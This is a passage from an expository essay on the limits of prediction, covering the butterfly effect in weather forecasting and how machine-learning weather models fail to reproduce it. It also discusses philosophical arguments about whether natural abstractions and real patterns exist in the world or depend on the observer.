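They also resolved an apparent contradiction. The mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya had proved that the standard equations for two-dimensional flow put no fixed limit on prediction, whatever the spectrum. Her proof relies on viscosity, which smooths out the smallest eddies. In air, this happens at about a millimetre, 32 halvings below 5,000 kilometres. With the figures above, eddies of that size turn over in about a sixth of a second. Below that scale ordinary chaos returns, and each halving of the error extends the forecast by roughly a sixth of a second. Gaining a day would take about half a million halvings, so the horizon is fixed in practice, even if it isn't in principle. For three-dimensional flow, *The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring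 and Seregin, 2014) describes it as an open question whether the equations themselves impose a limit.

### Evidence from the atmosphere

Aircraft measurements published in 1985 showed that the atmosphere's spectrum is close to *k*^(−3) for large weather systems and changes to about *k*^(−5/3) below 400 kilometres. Rotunno and Snyder (2008) report in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* that the main objection to Lorenz's model was its emphasis on results that use the shallower *k*^(−5/3) spectrum even for large systems.

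Correcting this changes the calculation but doesn't remove the horizon. Suppose eddies of 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 kilometres all have a turnover time of two days. An error then takes ten days to pass through these five sizes. All the smaller sizes together add at most 1.7 times two days, or 3.4 days, however small the eddies in which the error begins. Whether the total is finite depends only on the spectrum at the smallest scales above the viscous ones.

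The argument doesn't establish how long the horizon is, because the turnover times it relies on are only rough. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guaranteeing that predictability eventually decays doesn't give a rate, and that the first estimates came from very simple numerical models. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, in which errors doubled every five days. They also summarise later estimates. One study found that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend forecast skill outside the tropics to about 15 days. In pairs of nearly identical high-resolution simulations, errors levelled off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

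Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, show how the early growth happens in a physics-based simulation with a grid of 2.5 kilometres. They ran it five times, with starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's forecasts. Within 12 hours, the kinetic energy of the differences between runs had grown about 100,000-fold, mostly where it was raining. The differences then spread outward through gravity waves (ripples in the air like those on a pond) and through the outflow from the tops of storm clouds. After about two days they were growing in large weather systems and doubling roughly once a day.

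Today's forecasts mostly skip the early stages, because they start with large errors in large weather systems. According to Selz and Craig, the butterfly effect dominates only when starting errors fall below about 10% of their present size. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that large-scale errors may often set the limit on forecasts of storms and other medium-sized weather. The spectrum helps to explain this. If it is *k*^(−5/3) throughout, eddies around 1,000 kilometres across have about 100 times as much energy as eddies around one kilometre across. Knowing nothing about the small eddies then introduces no more error energy than an error of about 1% in the energy of the large ones.

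Forecasters usually measure skill by correlating the predicted and actual departures from normal for the time of year, and count a forecast as useful while the correlation is above 0.6. By this standard, leading forecasts of the pressure pattern about five kilometres up stay useful for around nine days, so they can still improve before they reach the fixed horizon. Small details can be harmless to a forecast a few days ahead and still make it impossible to forecast a month ahead.

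### Weather models that learn from data

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten physics-based models on many measures of forecast skill. They typically learn from about 40 years of past weather, reconstructed from observations with the help of a physics-based model. A network learns to predict the weather a number of hours ahead, and repeats that step to forecast further ahead.

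Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny errors grew only slowly in one such network, Pangu-Weather. Their 2026 study tested six models, including Pangu-Weather, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors didn't grow fast early on. In others they did, but they looked like evenly spread noise and had little to do with rain. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when the same network ran on a different type of processor. The networks' smooth forecasts can't be the only reason the effect is missing, because a physics-based model with an 80-kilometre grid made forecasts that were about as smooth and still produced it.

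Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors moved towards larger scales over time, but the models failed to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. The evidence for this second result comes mainly from NeuralGCM, whose forecasts initially differed very little at scales of about 400 kilometres and did not spread apart as expected. In the other three models, the differences at that scale started near their maximum, so they had little room to grow.

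Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that coarse-grained training data explain both why the networks forecast well and why they lack the butterfly effect. They tested this on an artificial system, also devised by Lorenz, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on different selections of the data. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. One trained on all the variables at short intervals showed rapid error growth, and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

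Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small scales on the large ones without representing the small scales themselves, so errors can't start there and spread. In the report's earlier notation, it learns an approximate rule *G* for macrostates without learning *F*. This helps a bounded learner, at least until departures from the average build up.

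Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Useful forecasts lasted 9.3 days with the longest step and 2.0 days with the shortest, and error growth looked more like the butterfly effect as the step shrank. This is weaker evidence than the artificial system provides, because a ten-day forecast applies the one-hour network 240 times, compared with ten for the 24-hour network, which gives its own mistakes more chances to accumulate. Pangu-Weather's designers also meant the short steps only to fill gaps, and the one-hour network produced too much variation at the smallest scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that it has the real butterfly effect.

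### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used a neural network called GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecast fit the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and they reduced the average forecast error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of cases, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed above the usual skill threshold for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

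Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the outcome to find the starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that starting conditions that produce such forecasts exist. They argue that this would be surprising if fast-growing small-scale errors ruined all large-scale forecasts after two weeks, and suggest that small scales may affect large ones only weakly. If so, it might not be a defect that neural networks lack the butterfly effect.

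Some of their evidence suggests that the adjustments corrected real errors. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and weather balloon data independently indicate that the reconstructed data make part of this circulation too weak. But adding only the average adjustment to every forecast reduced the error by just 1–2%. When Vonich and Hakim put the full adjusted conditions into Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21% on day four, compared with 62% in GraphCast on the same day. Some of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all the adjusted information, but much of GraphCast's improvement seems to have come from compensating for its own errors.

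The inference from these results to the atmosphere has another problem. Sensitivity to starting conditions, which makes prediction hard, also makes it easier to fit a known outcome. If differences double each day, a change of one part in a thousand can produce a full-sized difference ten days later. Lorenz's limit applies to forecasts made without knowing what disturbances small-scale weather will cause, but an optimiser fitting a known outcome may be able to compensate for those disturbances by adjusting about 10.8 million starting numbers.

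A follow-up study supports this worry. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each starting date. Changing about 90,000 of the network's numbers, a quarter of a percent of the total, also reduced the error at ten days by 86%. So we can't tell from a close fit to past weather whether the forecast error came from the starting conditions or the model.

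They then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this rule, the changed starting conditions alone improved GraphCast's forecasts by 31%, down from 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. Some of the correction therefore carries over between models. But Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day results are evidence of a longer limit on atmospheric predictability, because they can't tell how much of the correction is meaningful and how much is overfitting.

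Slow error growth inside a network isn't good evidence for a longer limit either. Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied an artificial system whose true equations are known and in which errors grow fast. A network trained on coarse data forecast the slow variables well, but its errors grew about eight times more slowly than those in the system itself. The network's predictability was a poor guide to the system's, and the same may be true for the atmosphere. The case for a fixed horizon of about two weeks still relies mostly on physics-based simulations, which could also be wrong. A real test would need forecasts that start with less than a tenth of today's errors.

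### What remains predictable

Even if the horizon is real, it applies to forecasts of the weather on a particular day. *Living with the butterfly effect*, an article from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), defines a "forecast skill horizon" as the time after which a set of forecasts is no better a guide than the usual range of weather for that time of year. This horizon is longer for averages over larger areas and longer periods. By 2013, ECMWF could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow, eastward-moving band of tropical rain, about 27 days ahead. It can predict monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, several months ahead.

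Averages stay predictable for longer partly because unpredictable ups and downs cancel. Suppose daily temperatures in some city vary around normal with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and warm and cold spells last about five days. A 90-day season then contains about 18 independent spells, so its average has a standard deviation of 4/√18, or about 0.9 °C. If El Niño raises temperatures there by 1 °C, the effect is hard to see on any one day but is about as large as the usual year-to-year variation in the seasonal average. Cancellation alone would only make the average close to normal. To predict a departure from normal, forecasters also need something that changes slowly, such as ocean temperature.

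Climate is the distribution of weather over many years, and it can be predictable even when no day's weather is. People can predict without knowing today's winds that next July will be warmer than next January in Berlin, because the city will get more sunlight. Similarly, nobody can predict one spin of a wheel of fortune, but the proportion of reds over many spins is stable. Changes in sunlight or greenhouse gases alter the distribution of weather, much as repainting some of the wheel's sections would change the proportion of reds.

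Climate scientists still can't ignore small scales. Clouds affect how much sunlight the Earth reflects, so a model has to get their average effect right, and that effect may change as the planet warms. A network that learned it from past weather might then be wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that simple data-driven models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to outside changes, and that weather networks struggle with extremes unlike any in their training data. So a coarse description that works well under familiar conditions can fail under new ones.

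The best coarse-graining also depends on how far ahead someone wants to predict. The positions of individual storms help forecast the day after tomorrow, but to forecast next season, it is better to average over them and track the ocean. *The real butterfly effect* adds that the effect comes and goes in the atmosphere, and that sets of forecasts can give advance warning of it. A forecaster can therefore give a definite answer when the forecasts in a set agree and a wide range when they don't.

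If we ask only questions whose answers we can predict, we may leave out the ones people most need answered. A farmer deciding what to plant can use a forecast of the season's average rainfall. But if the farmer needs to know whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now, the best available answer is how often it rains at that time of year.

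## Are levels of description in the world or in the observer?

Weather forecasters choose their summaries to suit their questions. If everyone does this, large-scale regularity might come from how observers sort things, and a different observer might find other regularities or none. We would then learn more about ourselves than about the world from the success of induction.

### Dennett's test for a real pattern

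In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, which lists every dot in a picture. On this test, a pattern is real even if nobody ever finds that description.

His examples include striped pictures with different amounts of noise. Suppose a picture has 900 dots in black and white stripes, and a faulty printer flips each dot with probability *p*. We can describe the stripes briefly and then specify which dots are wrong, which takes about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

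*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Chance of flipping a dot | Bits needed for the errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 1% noise, mentioning the stripes saves over 800 bits. At 50% it saves nothing, and the pattern has gone.

Dennett still left some choices to the observer. One person might describe some data with a simple pattern and many exceptions, while another uses a more complicated pattern and fewer exceptions. If both descriptions are shorter than the bit map, both patterns are real, and people can choose whichever suits their purposes.

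The test is too weak for a learner with limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator's output passes it, but no feasible learner can use the pattern, which is why epiplexity takes that limit into account.

### What survives over long distances

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has tried to explain why different observers should settle on the same summaries. *Abstractions are not Natural* states his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that some compact summaries are so useful for prediction that we should expect a wide variety of minds to converge on them.

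Part of his case is a result he named after the game of Telephone, in which people whisper a message down a line. *The Telephone Theorem* treats the whole world as such a game. Let *M*₀ be the state of some object, and let *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on be the states of successive layers around it. Each state depends only on the one before it.

1. The information about *M*₀ can't increase from one layer to the next.
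2. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off.
3. If two successive layers contain exactly the same amount of information about *M*₀, they imply the same probabilities for it. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states this step as a lemma. Those probabilities are then a conserved quantity, since one can calculate them from either layer.

Suppose the message is two bits long, and each person repeats the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time. After 20 people, the first bit is intact. The second is right only 50.6% of the time, so it carries about 0.0001 bits of information about the original.

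Wentworth applies this idea to a gas in *The Plan* (2025). Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. An air molecule collides about seven billion times a second. If each collision multiplies an error by 100, an error of 10⁻³⁰ of a molecule's width grows to a full width after 15 collisions, or about two nanoseconds. Soon only conserved quantities, such as energy and the number of molecules, help predict the gas. Wentworth thinks this is a property of the gas and would be equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

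Wentworth's conclusion about the gas still seems right, but it depends on chaos and limited precision as well as on the theorem. The theorem doesn't imply that only a few variables survive, because a line of people with perfect hearing would pass a message on intact. The classical laws of motion also lose no information about an isolated gas, since its exact state now determines its exact state earlier. Information disappears only for observers with limited precision, which includes every real observer.

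### Natural latents

A latent is an unobserved variable, such as the bias of a coin, that a model uses to explain observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a latent Λ as natural for two sets of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ. For someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ is no further help in predicting *X*₂.
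- Redundancy: either set alone is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and we don't know which. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ are single tosses, the coin's type satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because one toss identifies the type only 70% of the time. If they are batches of 100 tosses, the majority in either batch identifies the type with less than a one in 10,000 chance of error, so the type is very nearly a natural latent.

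If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, even 1,000 tosses reveal it only to within about three percentage points, so the exact bias doesn't qualify. Wentworth and Lorell instead consider which side comes up more often in a batch of 1,000 tosses. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in another. But the majority fails mediation, because even when it is known, one batch still helps to predict the next. For example, if heads is the majority, the first batch helps to show whether the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 95%.

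Their main theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but may explain them with different latents. If both latents satisfy mediation and Alice's is also natural, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. The exact version has a short proof.

1. We can calculate Alice's latent from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, and the answers always agree.
2. Given the value of Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too.
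3. Two quantities that are independent and always equal can't vary. Bob's latent therefore fixes the value of Alice's.

Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, or *X*₂. Both satisfy mediation trivially, so Alice's latent must be calculable from either one alone.

Temperature roughly meets both conditions for distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Any chunk is enough to estimate it, and given the temperature, the chunks' other details are independent of each other. A sample of the gas doesn't reveal whether the left half of a bottle contains an odd or even number of molecules, so that property doesn't qualify. *What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?* gives the example of a gear. One can measure its overall rotation at any point on the metal, while distant parts rattle independently.

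The natural summary of a system depends on which parts an observer chooses to compare, but once the observer has chosen, the physics determines what that summary is. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. The pistons share a pressure but can have different temperatures, so only pressure is natural across the two. Chunks of gas within one piston share both pressure and temperature, so both are natural there.

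The theorem has limits that matter for induction. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide up their observations, which observers with different senses might not do. Some systems, such as three tosses of a biased coin, have no natural latent. Alice's latent could also be a function of Bob's that nobody can feasibly compute, for example if Bob's is an encrypted version of hers. *The Plan* acknowledges that natural latents may identify the variables in a high-level law (which helps us choose φ) without revealing the law itself (*G*).

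### Observers made of macrostates

Martín Soto argues in *Why does generalization work?* that regularity depends partly on the observer. Nothing in a list of microstates marks pressure as important. Pressure matters to people because a large change in it can kill them, and people are themselves patterns among macrostates. The exact position of one electron is hard for us to track and hardly ever affects whether we live or die. Soto thinks both facts hold because our bodies and the pressure of the air belong to the same way of sorting microstates.

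On this view, observers will find that the things they care about are mostly regular, whatever they are made of. Soto then imagines a universe that looks completely random to us but might contain complex creatures that track their own patterns, arranged in a way we can't read. Even our own universe would look like a mess if someone shuffled all the positions in space before showing it to us.

Soto and Wentworth disagreed about whether pressure is a useful summary of a gas for someone who cares only about the position of one molecule. Soto thought it would be useless. Wentworth replied that it would still be part of the best available summary, because chaos soon makes all other information about the gas useless unless the person can measure it with extraordinary precision. He accepted that summaries depend on what an observer can measure. But he expects this dependence to fade as learners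 become more capable, since they can't know in advance what they will need to predict and can learn new abstractions when they need them. For instance, people can't see infrared light, but they have built cameras that detect it.

The history of science supports Wentworth to some extent, since physicists have discovered many things that human senses can't detect. But some macrostates depend on the distinctions people can make. If we remove the partition between one mole each of two different gases, their entropy rises by about 11.5 joules per kelvin. If the gases are the same, it doesn't rise. The physicist Edwin Jaynes pointed out that two varieties of a gas might differ in a way that nobody has discovered. Chemists would then correctly treat them as one gas until someone found a material that absorbed only one variety. At 300 kelvin, that person could get up to about 3,500 joules of work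 from the mixing. So the right description depends on what people can do, but the amount of work available to someone with the new material is a fact about the world.

### Could a scrambled world be full of patterns?

In the discussion of Soto's essay, one commenter argued that physics restricts which patterns can exist. Things can affect each other only if a signal has time to travel between them, and information usually degrades along the way. A large pattern that processes information therefore needs something like wires to connect its parts, and sorting microstates arbitrarily won't provide them.

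This is a good objection to sorting our own universe in arbitrary ways. It has less force against the shuffled universe, because shuffling positions changes only how the universe looks from outside. If each particle interacted with a few others before, it still does, and the inhabitants would notice no difference. But this also limits what Soto's example can establish, because whether some arrangement makes the interactions local is a fact about the world, and under most conceivable laws no arrangement does.

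The same commenter noted that some categories require more precise measurement than others. We can recognise red light with a rough measurement because its wavelengths are all in one range. If "red" meant a scattered set, such as 402, 505 and 780 nanometres, we would have to measure each wavelength precisely. Another creature might perceive those three as similar, but it is hard to see how its eyes would work, because materials mostly respond to nearby wavelengths in similar ways.

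Keeping precise records takes energy, too. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. This heat is negligible for a record of colours but not for a record of individual molecules. Recording six numbers for each molecule in a litre of air, with ten bits per number, takes about 1.5 × 10²⁴ bits. The record would be out of date within a nanosecond or so. Erasing and replacing it that often would take at least four trillion watts, about a fifth of the power that humanity uses.

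Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, argues more broadly that any physical learner must coarse-grain, because raw observations almost never recur. A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about 10³⁰ images. If all were equally likely, someone who saw 30 a second for 80 years would have about a one in 400 million chance of seeing a repeat. This shows that learners need to coarse-grain, but not which coarse-graining they should use. Li also claims that limits on energy force learners to use discrete symbols. That claim is weaker, because it relies on a postulated limit on the complexity of the rule governing a learner's transitions, whereas Landauer's principle concerns only the number of bits erased.

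Another commenter objected that the map needed to decode a random-looking universe might be larger than the universe. Soto replied that any limit on the map's complexity would be arbitrary. For induction, the limit isn't arbitrary, because the learner has to store the map or something equivalent. Dennett's test also applies here. We can turn a million random bits into a million 0s by flipping the right ones, but the list of which bits to flip is itself a million random bits, so the pattern is now in the list and the description is no shorter.

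Some scrambled worlds pass the test. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to process encrypted data without decrypting it. Such a computer could simulate a city, and anyone without the key would see only noise. Soto accepts this as an example of what he has in mind. But very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves, so nearly all random-looking worlds have no short key. The suggestion that every random-looking universe is as full of patterns as ours therefore seems wrong if we count the decoding map as part of the description.

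### Do separately trained systems form similar representations?

If the best summaries belong to the world, neural networks trained separately should arrive at similar ones. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this is happening, and called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis. In one test, they gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then measured how often the two agreed about which items were most alike. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong or weak agreement.

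Rishi Jha and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2025. They translated between the internal codes of different text models without seeing any pairs of codes for the same text, which would be impossible if the codes had no structure in common. Wentworth and Lorell also cite successful merges of separate models, but those models are often fine-tuned from the same original and would be similar anyway.

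Other results count against convergence. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues found similar detectors for edges and curves in several vision networks, but described their evidence as anecdotal. They also found units that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared networks that produced nearly identical pictures. Some had evolved through many small changes selected by people, and others had been trained in the standard way. The evolved networks had very different internal structures from the trained ones.

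Even strong convergence would be hard to interpret. Critics argued in 2026 that current systems all learn from human photographs, writing and measurements, so they may be converging on a human view of the world. Adding satellite images and medical scans broadens the data, but people also designed those instruments and decided where to point them. The critics don't deny that the environment strongly influences what networks learn. A better test would compare systems with different sensors and goals. Until someone runs that test, the case for natural abstractions rests more on examples like the gas than on neural networks.

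### Do observers exist only where there is order?

Soto also suggests why our physics produces large-scale patterns. Observers are themselves such patterns, so no one would exist to ask the question in a universe without them. This may well explain some of the order in our past, but it may not give us any reason to expect order tomorrow.

Suppose there are 1,024 worlds, and in each one a coin toss decides every hour whether order continues. If order ends, it never returns and all observers die. After ten hours, about one world still has observers. They remember ten hours of order, and selection fully explains why, since observers survive only where order has lasted. But the chance that their world stays orderly for another hour is still one half.

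The history of a world up to now settles whether it contains observers now, so their existence gives someone who knows that history no further evidence about tomorrow. In Builes's example, the two books agree about everything so far, so both worlds contain the same observers until one of the worlds falls apart.

Anyone who is alive tomorrow will find that enough order has persisted for them to survive, but survival doesn't require much order. For example, emeralds could turn blue overnight without killing anyone. It may be sensible to plan only for futures in which one survives, because plans make no difference in the others, but those futures include ones in which such changes happen.

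Selection appears to support predictions only if we add an assumption about laws. Suppose we give half of the initial weight to worlds where a fair coin toss decides whether each hour is orderly, and half to worlds with permanent laws, one in a thousand of which are orderly. After ten orderly hours, the chance that the next hour will be orderly is about 75%, and after twenty it is over 99.9%. The chance rises because we gave some weight to permanent laws, and we must justify that weight to answer Hume's argument.

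Selection by itself doesn't explain all the past order we seem to see. If all microstates are equally likely, small pockets of order are far more common than large ones. A fluctuation that gathers 100 molecules in one half of a box is about 10³⁰ times as likely as one that gathers 200. Physicists have therefore worried about Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance out of disordered matter, with false memories. Such a brain needs far less order than a planet with a history of evolution. If we reasoned only from the fact that we exist, we should expect to be Boltzmann brains and to fall apart in a moment. The Past Hypothesis avoids this conclusion for the past, but it is a separate assumption about the world.

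### Müller's world without laws

In *Law without law* (2017), the physicist Markus Müller instead starts from the observer, without assuming an external world or laws of physics. He represents an observer's state as a string of bits that encodes everything the observer remembers and perceives. His single postulate is that a version of Solomonoff's prior gives the actual chances of what any observer experiences next, whatever that observer believes.

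He derives several features of an ordinary world in a shorter account, *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017).

1. Regularities tend to persist. Suppose a computable yes-or-no test has given "yes" after each of the first *n* observations, and "no" always remains possible. The chance that the next answer is "no" is then below 1/*n*, for all but finitely many *n*.
2. Simple laws can emerge. For any computable law μ, there is a probability of at least 2^(−*K*(μ)) that the observer's chances eventually match those that μ gives.
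3. The process that calculates μ then acts as an external world. It contains parts the observer can't see but can usefully guess at, like a car behind a bend in the road.
4. Under some further assumptions, the chances for two observers who meet eventually agree, so they share a world.

Müller thinks this also removes the worry about Boltzmann brains. Someone with memories of an ordinary life on a planet should expect that life to continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are, because describing a sudden collapse would take many more bits. *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) develops the approach further and treats the external world as an approximate description.

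The derivation is elegant, but it doesn't justify induction. Solomonoff proved that his learner succeeds if the world is computable. Müller keeps the mathematics and assumes that the learner's probabilities are the true ones. He is therefore assuming regularity in experience instead of in matter, and Hume's question of why we should believe such an assumption still applies. The grue problem also returns. "Every emerald so far is green" and "every emerald so far is grue" are both tests that have always given "yes", so the first result applies to both. This isn't a contradiction, because the result allows finitely many exceptions and sets no limit on when they end. Müller expects simpler tests to settle sooner, but which tests are simpler again depends on the choice of language.

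His numerical guarantee is also small. For a law with a 1,000-bit program, the second result guarantees only that the probability is at least about 10⁻³⁰¹. Many laws contribute to the total, but Müller doesn't know whether an observer's chances must eventually match some computable law. He considers it a major weakness that the chances depend on the observer's whole history, including parts the observer no longer remembers. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) notes that his approach doesn't attempt to derive the known laws of motion. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised to take account of work from 2026) concludes that its strongest results hold only for a particular formal model.

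The postulate also guarantees too little for a bounded learner. Müller's example of a very simple law is a fair coin toss, and a pseudorandom generator also has a short program. In either world, all his theorems could hold for an observer that never found a large-scale pattern to help it predict the next bit.
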